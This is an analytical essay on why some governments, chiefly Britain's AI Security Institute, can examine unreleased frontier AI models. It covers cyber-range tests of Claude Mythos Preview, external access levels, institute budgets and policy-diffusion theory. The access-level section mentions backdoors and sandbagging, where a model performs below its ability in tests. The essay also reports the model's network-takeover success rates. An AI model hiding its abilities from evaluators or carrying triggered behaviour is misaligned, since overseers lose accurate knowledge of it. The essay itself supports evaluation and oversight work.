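# Why some governments can examine frontier AI and others cannot

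## What examining frontier AI takes, and which governments can do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and plan a long piece of work without separate training for each task. Only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models. These frontier developers mostly keep the trained models on their own servers, so outsiders can only send inputs and read the outputs, and normally only after release.

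A government that wants to know what a new model can do has to rely on what the developer publishes, or persuade the developer to let the government's own people test the model. Most governments rely on the publications. A few test models themselves, sometimes before release and usually through an AI safety institute, a state-backed technical body that tests advanced models or develops ways to test them. The oldest is Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Few governments have much scrutiny capacity, meaning the ability to find out for themselves what a frontier model can do and how well its safeguards work.

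### Why a government might want its own tests

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), British ministers argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard and that most evaluations of the top models took place inside the companies, where nobody else could verify the results. They wanted the new institute to "minimise surprise". They also acknowledged that a test may miss what a model can do, and said the institute would never certify a system as safe.

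A developer has since reported problems that support the argument. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that it found oversights late in its testing that had put it at risk of underestimating its models' capabilities. It added that its judgments increasingly rest on subjective impressions, because the model already gets top marks on many objectively scored tests. A second tester with different methods looks useful in that situation.

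A university or a non-profit could also be that second tester and meet most of the ministers' complaints. The argument for governments in particular is that some national-security tests require very sensitive knowledge, and ministers held that only governments could run them. To test whether a model gives real help with a weapon, for example, the tester has to know what real help would look like.

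### One test from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a useful example because its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, gives the set-up along with the score. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to a small number of partners, for defensive work, because it had found the model so good at discovering and exploiting software flaws. MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026) dates the institute's results to 13 April.

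The institute first needed access to the model. Anthropic reports in its system card that it gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, "including government organizations", for tests on cyber attack, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) mostly concerns public services and economic growth, but in one clause the science department and Anthropic agree to continue their joint research on capabilities and security risks through AISI. The two sides describe the memorandum as voluntary and not legally binding, but they left room for binding agreements elsewhere, so a private contract may well exist.

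AISI then had to choose the tasks. It has a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. But each exercise tests a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines. AISI had built a cyber range to test this, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

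The testers then gave the model network access, told it to attack, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so this limit determines how long it can work. The testers repeated the test ten times because a model does not act the same way each time it is given the same task.

Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of the 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The results show that the model can take over the whole network, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from about 11% to 60%.

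The finding's implications for real networks are less clear. The range had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it a way in. The test may also understate the model's ability, because performance was still rising at the 100-million-token limit and an attacker with a larger budget would probably get further. Mythos Preview also failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its skill with industrial equipment is unknown.

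In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for solving Cooling Tower, a range that had defeated every earlier model. A government that can test a model only once before release may have an out-of-date result a month later.

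### Four inputs

The Mythos test needed people, access to the model, money with computing power, and a mandate.

The people matter more than the short description of the test suggests, because somebody has to build the range. In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, "Zero Energy", a well-defended network in which the designers had planted no route for an attacker. The institute needed five months to design, build and secure it, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but a mistake in the router's configuration still gave the models a better starting position than the builders had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened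 cyber range* (2026).

The computing for a single run was cheap by comparison. Help Net Security gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for the slower GPT-6 Astra. An institute's total computing cost is much larger, because it repeats such runs across many models and kinds of risk and also needs computers for its own research. Still, in cyber testing at least, money seems to matter mainly for paying salaries.

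A mandate is a standing instruction from the government to do this work, along with an official place within the state. It gives security agencies an official partner to share their knowledge with, and it gives the people doing the work a way to get their findings to ministers. The AI Security Institute lists all four inputs on its site: over 100 technical staff, pre-deployment access (permission to test a model before its developer releases it), £66 million a year with priority use of public supercomputers, and backing from the prime minister's office.

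These inputs are poor substitutes for one another. A government with money can hire staff and buy computers within a year or two, but the developer decides whether to grant access to a model before deployment. That access is of little use to a government that hasn't hired testers.

### How deep the access goes

Two governments can both have "access" to a model but be able to discover quite different things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how far into the model a tester can reach, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the tester has. It combines these into three access levels, which are its interpretation of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but is vague about what that means.

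At Access Level 1 (AL1), or black-box access, testers send prompts and read the model's answers and written reasoning. They also get versions of the model without safety training, can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and have at least 20 business days. The developer gives them basic facts, such as the model's standing instructions and the hazardous topics in its training data. Testers at this level can find obvious weaknesses and roughly measure the model's abilities. AL1 is enough for a range like The Last Ones, because testers only have to set a goal and watch.

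Black-box testing can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a tester who asks a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 100 is about 0.90). At AL2, grey-box access, testers can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each possible next token, so they can calculate the chance of that answer without waiting for it to appear. They may also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data, which can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. They can also see how the safety filters respond, which helps them target their attacks on the safeguards.

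AL3 gives white-box testers full access to the model. They can read and change its activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, and they receive the developer's full internal test reports and more than 20 business days. They may therefore catch backdoors (behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) and sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability in a test. The evidence that white-box methods catch more comes from models whose parameters are public. Charnock and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has tried these methods on a closed frontier model.

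Actual practice matches the levels only loosely. UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, far short of the AL1 minimum. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have shown the British and American institutes the architecture and known vulnerabilities of their safeguards, which Charnock and colleagues cite as a model for AL2, and UK AISI confirms that it received non-public tools and safeguard details. The proposal is also weakened by its reliance on what companies have made public about access, and Charnock and colleagues base their confidence that developers can contain the risk of leaks largely on practice in other industries.

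### Examining is not the same as forbidding

None of the four inputs is a legal power over developers. The British government wrote in 2023 that its institute "is not a regulator" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. People still mistake AISI for a regulator, and MLex called it one in its headline on the Mythos test. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* repeated that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

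AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before AISI regained access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex as saying that an institute in this position "has no teeth". Although voluntary access can stop suddenly, it can evidently also be extensive, since OpenAI and Anthropic handed over the details of their safeguards without any law requiring it.

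The EU AI Office, by contrast, has enforcement powers under the AI Act. But a regulator can demand documents and still lack the people to check them, so legal power and the capacity to examine AI should be assessed separately.

### The bodies

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) is an early typology written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The "first wave" consists of the British, American and Japanese institutes, which are technical government bodies with a specific mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They mainly do evaluations, which they support through research, standards and international cooperation. Araujo and colleagues treated the EU AI Office, set up around the same time, as a different kind of body because it regulates. They thought Singapore's and Canada's bodies might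 turn out similar to the first wave, and that France, with its emphasis on innovation, might be starting a second.

They also recorded criticisms that the institutes specialise too narrowly, duplicate the work of existing standards bodies, and are so close to industry that their impartiality may suffer. An institute that depends on developers for access will find the last criticism hard to escape.

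The table follows their account of October 2024, except for the British row and the American centre's present name.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Founded | Legal status | Tests of unreleased models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | AI Security Institute | 2023 | Research body in the science department, no regulatory powers | Yes |
| US | AI Safety Institute, now CAISSI | 2023 | Centre in the Commerce Department, no regulatory powers as of 2024 | Yes |
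| EU | AI Office | 2024 | Regulator within the European Commission | Not established |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Government institute, no regulatory powers as of 2024 | Not established |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Setup funding 2022, institute role 2024 | Existing government body with a new task | Not established |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Funding announced 2024 | Planned government institute | Not established |
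| France | AI Evaluation Center | By 2024 | Government evaluation body | Not established |
| China | Chinese AI Safety Network | By 2024 | Group of organisations with weak government links | Not established |

The US government has been able to examine frontier models since 2024. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums giving the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* in Communications of the ACM. The US and UK institutes also published a joint pre-deployment test in 2024.

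South Korea, Australia and India were not among the seven jurisdictions that Araujo and colleagues counted in October 2024. They noted that discussion in India focused more on health, education and agriculture. The group has since grown, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number of other countries with a body like AISI at ten.

"Not established" does not mean "no". The external testing section of Anthropic's system card does not name the government organisations that received Mythos Preview, and a government with access may have reasons not to disclose it.

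## The proposed explanations and how to test them

Nobody seems to have published a study that tests why Britain and the United States can examine unreleased models while most other governments apparently can't. Araujo and colleagues left the question of why safety institutes emerged outside the scope of their typology. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, note that the institutes cluster in Western and high-income Asian countries, but they don't try to separate the effect of wealth from that of other things these countries share. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) compares strategies rather than institutes, and says there is no set method for measuring convergence. The closest match is *The politics of AI governance*, a project at Cambridge's Bennett School that studies why countries differ in their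 AI policies and how those policies spread. Its public description mentions neither results nor safety institutes.

The six common explanations are therefore still hypotheses. Each is only useful if it predicts something that could turn out false.

### Six causal chains

The political explanation starts with salience, the attention leaders and the public give to a risk. Leaders who worry about catastrophic risk create a testing body, fund it, and ask the heads of AI companies for access. If this is right, capacity should grow after attention rises and shrink after it fades. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes UK AISI as vulnerable in this way, because it has no basis in legislation and politicians have already changed its scope. If an institute kept its staff and access long after ministers lost interest, that would suggest salience matters for founding one but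 much less for keeping it going.

Leverage is anything that gives a developer reason to grant a government access: law, market, contracts, useful expertise or diplomatic pressure. The company weighs the drawbacks of sharing a model, such as staff time and the risk of leaks, against what it gains by agreeing. In the simplest version of this explanation, the host state should get the earliest and deepest access because it has legal authority over the developer's headquarters and parent company, and other governments' access should rise with the size of their markets. Britain doesn't fit this version well. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, the British institute was the only non-American body with access to judge Claude Mythos. Expertise or diplomacy might explain that, but there are so many possible kinds of leverage that one will fit almost any case in hindsight, so a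 fair test has to name the kind in advance.

Money pays for salaries and computing, so richer states should spend more on testing, and states that spend more should test more models in greater depth. Either prediction could fail without the other, because a rich government may spend nothing on testing and a well-funded institute may spend its budget on other things.

According to the hiring explanation, governments differ in how easily they can turn a budget into a technical team. An engineer with an offer from a frontier developer is unlikely to wait months for a job on a civil-service pay scale. A government that can hire quickly and pay outside its normal scales should therefore build a team sooner than an equally rich one that can't. The clearest test is whether a country's technical staff numbers change soon after it changes its hiring rules. If a government has built a strong team under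 ordinary rules, flexible hiring isn't necessary.

Security agencies already employ people who break into computer systems or study weapons, and they know how to protect secrets. They can lend an institute staff and sensitive knowledge. If this help explains why some governments can examine frontier AI, their advantage should show up in tests on cyber attack and weapons, and hardly at all in tests on, say, manipulation. A government that is equally good at both kinds of test probably owes its capacity to something else.

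Finally, local talent may matter because many researchers don't want to move abroad and sensitive jobs may be closed to foreigners. If so, governments should be better able to examine frontier AI where more machine-learning researchers live, even in countries without a frontier developer. Finding a country with many researchers and no testing would show that local talent isn't enough, while finding a capable institute staffed mainly from abroad would show that it isn't necessary.

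### Adding up the inputs, or looking for the scarcest

The factors in these explanations affect testing through its four inputs. Salience mainly provides the mandate, and leverage mainly provides access. Hiring rules, security agencies and local talent all affect the supply of people. How a shortage of one input affects testing overall depends on how the inputs combine.

In an additive model, capacity is the sum or average of the inputs, so a surplus of one makes up for a lack of another. In a weakest-link model, capacity equals the lowest input. The table applies both models to two hypothetical states, with inputs scored from 0 to 10.

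| Invented state | People | Access | Money | Mandate | Additive (average) | Weakest-link (minimum) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northland | 8 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Southmark | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Northland is the more capable state under the additive model and the less capable one under the weakest-link model. The models also have different implications for what a state should improve. If Northland raises its money score from 9 to 10, its additive capacity rises to 6.25 and its weakest-link capacity stays at 1. If it instead raises access from 1 to 3, its additive capacity rises to 6.5 and its weakest-link capacity rises to 3. Southmark's capacity is harder to raise under the weakest-link model, because improving any one input has no effect while the other three stay at 4.

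The choice of model also changes what counts as evidence. If money is necessary and the weakest-link model is right, many rich states will still have little capacity because they lack access or people. The correlation between wealth and capacity may therefore be weak even though money matters. But no state should have high capacity and very little money. One such state would be stronger evidence against the claim that money is necessary than any number of rich states that test nothing.

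Real institutes probably fall somewhere between the two models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which discusses the options of states that depend on foreign AI, treats people as a weakest link: "None of it works without people able to evaluate, adapt and operate these systems." Access is easier to replace, at least in part. A government without a developer's permission can still test open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run because their trained parameters are public. A government with money can also hire the people it lacks, if its hiring rules allow it. Taking the minimum also makes sense only if the scores are comparable. The example assumes that a 4 for people is as limiting as a 4 for access, but nobody has a scale that would establish this for real governments.

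### What political science predicts

Researchers on state capacity study why some governments carry out their decisions better than others. In *Bureaucracy and Growth* (1999), Peter Evans and James Rauch scored the main economic agencies of 35 developing countries on whether they recruited on merit and offered predictable, rewarding careers. Countries with higher scores had faster economic growth between 1970 and 1990, even after allowing for initial income and education. Applied to AI testing, their findings suggest that governments with a professional civil service and long careers would do best. The hiring explanation also depends on able staff, but it predicts an advantage for governments that can bypass their civil service's rules. Studying a country with an excellent civil service but no exemptions from its pay scales would help to decide between the two explanations.

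Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) defines an agency as autonomous when politicians defer to it even though they would have preferred something else. Carpenter argues that American agencies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries earned this deference through a reputation for work that nobody else could do, and through allies in many different groups. If the same is true of AI institutes, a record of useful tests could protect an institute that has no founding law, and institutes with such a record should survive changes of government better than those without one.

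Policy diffusion theory is about how governments influence one another. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) defines diffusion as occurring when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's decision. The null hypothesis is that governments decide independently. For example, several governments might have founded institutes within months of each other only because they were all reacting to the same new AI models.

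Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, distinguish three mechanisms. In learning, policy makers respond to a policy's success or failure elsewhere. In competition, they respond to governments that want the same resources. In emulation, they do what seems appropriate given what others do. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, add coercion by a more powerful government and use the word imitation for copying another government to resemble it. In their example, a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing somebody burn a hand has learned from the action, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating the actor.

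If governments were learning from each other, they should have waited for results and copied what worked. If they were emulating each other, they should have copied the name and form quickly, whether or not they could get access to models. If they were competing, institutes should have appeared where governments were courting the same AI companies. The early dates don't fit learning well. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024, too soon to know whether the idea worked. Araujo and colleagues write that the British process heavily influenced all three, which points to emulation, though the three governments could also have been reacting partly to the same new technology.

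Governments that founded institutes later may have had another reason. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, reports that over twenty countries affirmed the role of safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Simmons and colleagues point out that diffusion is typically uncoordinated, so a government that founded an institute to keep a joint pledge wasn't necessarily copying anyone.

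All four of Shipan and Volden's mechanisms usually make a government more likely to adopt a policy once its neighbours have, so the spread of a policy can't show which one is at work. They separated the mechanisms by following smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000, using a different indicator for each mechanism. Their indicator for learning was how widely other cities in the state had adopted a restriction, and their indicator for imitation was whether the nearest bigger city had. They found evidence for all four mechanisms, and the effect of imitation faded fastest. But their indicator for learning only makes sense for policies that proved successful, as the smoking laws did, and nobody has yet shown that safety institutes are successful.

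Even a perfect diffusion study would mostly explain which governments set up an institute. A government can copy the name within weeks without having any testers or a model for them to test.

### Too few cases, and causes that move together

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts eleven members of the Network, the international group of AI safety institutes founded in 2024. If each of the six explanations is either present or absent in a country, there are 64 possible combinations, and eleven members can fill at most eleven of them. With eleven cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to pass the usual 5% significance test. If a researcher tests six independent explanations that are all false, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). A study limited to the Network would also leave out countries that had money and researchers but founded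 no institute, and those countries could show that money and researchers are not enough.

The causes also tend to occur together. The United States has developers, money, security agencies and researchers, so nearly every explanation fits its capacity. Governments with only some of these advantages are more informative. China, for example, has its own developers and researchers, and the European Union has legal power over companies based elsewhere.

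The public record is incomplete because some government testing is secret. CEPA, for example, mentions classified assessments by the American government. Governments that test through their security agencies have the most reason to keep that work secret, so public sources probably understate how much those agencies contribute.

Skilled staff and access to models can also reinforce each other. Access to unreleased models presumably attracts researchers who could earn more in industry. Skilled researchers find flaws that developers want to know about, which gives developers a reason to share the next model. A correlation between staff and access therefore can't show which came first. If this effect is strong, a country with no other advantage could turn a head start of a few months into a large lead.

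### What each kind of evidence can show

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing, assesses how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August 2026. The 13 high-income countries did clearly better overall, which fits the money explanation. But the eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones were at similar levels, so preparedness doesn't rise steadily with income, although three countries are very few to judge by. The World Internet Conference concludes that income levels "do not fully explain" the differences.

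However, its figures are a poor measure of scrutiny capacity. They record public arrangements such as rules, standards and evaluation programmes, and a country can do well on them without ever having tested an unreleased model. Fewer than 40% of the countries have relatively stable arrangements even for the indicator that covers red teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses and ways to misuse a system. The Conference attributes this uneven progress to a need for specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment, which is plausible, but it doesn't test that explanation against others. Such figures are most useful for finding exceptions, such as a government that tests a lot with little money.

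The history of a single government can show the order of events, which a table of scores usually can't. A history of Britain's decisions in 2023, for example, can show whether the prime minister's interest came before the money, and whether access came before or after the hiring. Knowing that order helps separate the effect of staff on access from the effect of access on staff. But a history can't show what would have happened under a less interested prime minister, and the people who took part have reason to overstate their own role.

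Sudden changes in access come closest to an experiment. For example, UK AISI went 17 days without new models after the White House's reported request in September 2026. The institute's staff, budget and mandate are unlikely to have changed much in that time. If the reports are right, the host state's request was the main thing that changed, and it was enough to stop the testing of new models, as the weakest-link model predicts. The interruption is much weaker evidence about how Britain first got access, because the White House's ability to block the arrangement doesn't mean it brought the arrangement about.

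## Budgets and staff numbers compared

The United States has an economy nearly eight times the size of Britain's but spends less on testing, which contradicts the money explanation's first prediction, that richer states spend more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the budget of the American centre, CAISSI, at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

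### Britain and the United States

The press gives different ratios for the two budgets because each budget has more than one figure. The research spending plans of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allocate AISI £66 million for 2025-26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. Its annual report (DSIT, 2026) repeats the four-year total of £240 million. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the centre is spreading over two years.

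Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, eight times CAISSI's $10 million, so the Associated Press probably used the 2026-27 plan. Transformer's ratio of "almost six times" is consistent with dividing £66 million ($88 million) by $15 million.

Neither ratio seems to include the latest British funding. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI. It gives no period for this money, although it does for some smaller items. If AISI spends the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it will have a total of £100 million a year, or about $134 million, which is 13 times CAISI's present appropriation.

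Some of the larger sums in the same British budget are easily mistaken for AISI funding. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, counts more than £415 million for AI security, but most of that is for biosecurity and cyber defence. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a body separate from AISI, the National Agentic Security Unit, to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

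Staff numbers are harder to compare. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. AISI has over 100 technical staff, so if the same ratio holds for them, CAISI has a few dozen at most.

AISI's budget excludes its priority access to public computing, which the institute values at over £1.5 billion. DSIT has committed £1 billion to a twentyfold expansion of the national AI research computers. AISI shares these machines with other researchers, so it would be wrong to add their price to its budget. They also help less with closed models than with open-weight models and AISI's own research. There seems to be no equivalent public figure for CAISI. Transformer reports that the US Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so the American government as a whole is better equipped than one would guess from CAISI's $10 million.

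### The other institutes

Good figures for the other institutes are scarce. Most of their figures in the table come from veda.ng (2026), an essay that collects published numbers but often relies on other people's summaries. I have marked these figures "lead", meaning they still need confirmation from a budget document or the institute itself.

| Body | Figure | Year | Source | Comparability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
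| UK AISI | £66m budget | 2025-26 | DSIT | Annual; covers research as well as testing |
| UK AISI | £60m a year | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | DSIT | Multi-year plan, before the October 2026 addition |
| UK AISI | £120m extra | Announced 2026 | HM Treasury | Period unknown, so not an annual figure |
| UK AISI | More than £15m in grants | 2026 | AI Security Institute | Grant money for outside researchers; may overlap with the budget |
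| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff | 2025-26 | DSIT | Excludes policy and operations staff |
| UK AISI | Priority access to over £1.5bn of computing | 2026 | AI Security Institute | Shared machines, not annual spending |
| US CAISSI | $10m appropriation | Fiscal 2026 | FedScoop | Annual |
| US CAISSI | About $15m | 2026 | Transformer | Includes half of a two-year loan |
| US CAISSI | Less than a third of AISI's staff | 2026 | Transformer | Ratio only |
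| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff | 2026 | veda.ng | Lead; includes regulatory and coordination staff |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m | 2024 | veda.ng | Lead; set-up money, not an annual budget |
| Japan | About 23 staff | By 2026 | veda.ng | Lead; may include coordination staff |
| Singapore | S$10m a year | By 2026 | veda.ng | Lead |
| Canada | C$50m | Pledged 2024 | veda.ng | Lead; a pledge, with spending so far unclear |
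| India | ₹204.6m | By 2026 | veda.ng | Lead; a wider programme on trustworthy AI |
| South Korea, Australia | Not established | – | – | – |

Many of the EU AI Office's 125 people probably never test a model, because the Office enforces a law, so its headcount doesn't show that it has a larger testing team than AISI. South Korea's 2026 AI budget, ₩10.1 trillion according to veda.ng, is even more misleading as a comparison, because it pays for national AI policy in general and doesn't show the safety institute's budget or staff.

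veda.ng also passes on a think-tank estimate from October 2024 that most institutes had around $10 million a year. If that is roughly right, CAISSI's budget is ordinary. Yet CAISSI's predecessor was testing unreleased models in 2024, and for most of the others there is no public evidence of such tests. A difference in testing budgets can't explain that.

The evidence better supports the explanation's other prediction, that bigger spenders test in greater depth. AISI has the largest known budget and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT. Transformer points out that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISSI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers choose what to list and in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments.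 Still, it is what one would expect if a larger team finds more vulnerabilities.

### Spending relative to the economy

Comparing each government's spending with its country's GDP takes into account what the country could afford. I assume rounded GDPs of $4 trillion for Britain and $31 trillion for the United States, which are close enough for a gap this large.

- Britain: £60 million × 1.34 = about $80 million. $80 million ÷ $4 trillion = 0.00002, or **$20 per $1 million of GDP**.
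- United States: $10 million ÷ $31 trillion = 0.00000032, or **$0.32 per $1 million of GDP**.

Britain therefore spends about 60 times as much relative to its economy. Counting the loan raises the American figure to $0.48 and lowers the ratio to about 40. The United States would have to spend about $620 million a year to match the British rate. A bill from Congressman Jay Obernolte would give CAISSI a legal basis and $20 million a year. According to FedScoop, he thinks CAISSI will eventually need closer to $100 million, which is about a sixth of the amount needed to match the British rate.

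The United States isn't short of money for AI. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports a pledge 500 times the size of CAISSI's annual appropriation. Congress and the White House have kept CAISSI small for political reasons. National wealth is therefore a bad guide to how much money a government's testing body has.

Spending as a share of GDP measures a government's effort but is a poor guide to what its team can do. Capacity depends on the absolute amount, and in particular on whether the government can pay for the smallest useful team. A cyber range costs about the same to build in a small country as in a large one, and testing a model on it is just as hard.

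### What a minimal team would cost

Suppose a government wants 20 specialists who can test a few models a year for cyber, chemical and biological risks. The estimate below is mine, in millions of US dollars a year. Staff costs include taxes and pensions, and the range is wide because pay differs between countries.

| Item | Central assumption | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
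| 20 specialists | $300,000 each | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 8 support staff | $150,000 each | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Computing and model use | About 7,000 long test runs | 1.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Secure premises and systems | Building costs spread over five years, plus upkeep | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Outside experts | Contracts to design specialised tests | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | | **6.8** | **12.7** | **24.6** |

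The number of test runs assumes that each costs $429, the higher of the two median costs on Zero Energy, so $3 million pays for about 7,000. The cost of secure premises is the least certain, because a government that can borrow rooms and cleared staff from a security agency might pay very little, while one that has to start from nothing could pay more than the high figure.

AISI's budget provides a rough check on the $13 million estimate. Dividing its £60 million by 100 technical staff gives £600,000 each, or about $0.8 million, so 20 people would cost $16 million. That rate is somewhat too high for a minimal team, because AISI has more than 100 technical staff and pays for a lot of research that such a team could skip. The $13 million estimate therefore seems about right, and it is more than Congress gives CAISI.

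There is no agreed threshold for when a state can't afford a team that costs $13 million a year. I'll use a generous one and say that a state can't afford the team if it would take more than 0.1% of all government spending. That rules out governments that spend less than $13 billion a year. If governments spend a fifth of GDP, the cut-off is an economy of about $65 billion. Roughly half of the world's states have smaller economies than that, and lack of money may be enough to explain why they can't examine frontier AI.

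Wealth is not enough to explain which states have joined the Network. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the American think tank CSIS, lists the founding members as the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Kenya has by far the smallest economy, at roughly $130 billion, and even the high estimate of $25 million would just pass the test there. Germany and Italy are far richer, had signed the founding statement and were potential members, but Kenya took the final place, which is the opposite of what wealth would predict. However, membership does not prove testing capacity, and the EU's seat may have made separate German and Italian seats seem unnecessary.

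A stricter test is whether a state could pay for the team without spending a larger share of its GDP than Britain does. At Britain's rate of $20 per $1 million of GDP, spending $13 million requires an economy of $650 billion. Japan, South Korea, Canada, France, Australia, Germany, Italy and India are all well above that. Singapore is a little below it and Kenya far below. I conclude that lack of money can't explain why most large economies don't test unreleased models, but that a small state has to give the problem higher priority than Britain does to spend the same amount.

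### Where money does matter

A single year's budget doesn't show how long the money will last. The government has set DSIT's capital budgets, which include research, up to 2029-30, according to the department's memorandum to Parliament (DSIT, 2026). AISI can therefore plan a test range that will take years to prove useful, or offer a researcher work beyond the next budget. CAISSI has had the same appropriation for three years in a row, but Congress has to approve it each time, and the loan covers only two years.

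A multi-year plan can still change. DSIT described its figures as a guide, and £60 million a year was enough only "to maintain current operations". With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029-30 would buy 16% less than £66 million did in 2025-26. In July 2026, according to Computer Weekly, a minister announced that AISI would leave DSIT, which had made the plan, and become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The extra £120 million three months later suggests that AISI's funding survived the move. It helps that AISI costs little by DSIT's standards, since £60 million is about 0.4% of the department's £15.2 billion capital budget.

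Computing costs could become a more serious obstacle. As models become able to work on a task for longer, testers have to run them for longer to find out what they can do. If a run on a future range uses ten times as many tokens at the same price per token, the $3 million in the central estimate pays for about 700 runs instead of 7,000. Those runs have to cover several models and several kinds of risk, with repeats. Prices may fall fast enough to prevent this, as GPT-6.2 Astra's cheaper runs on Zero Energy suggest, but testers always need the newest models, which are rarely the cheapest.

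Developers could cover part of the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. That is more than three years of AISI's planned budget. A small institute could run far more tests with a fraction of that amount, but it would depend on the companies for computing as well as access, and a company could withdraw both at once.

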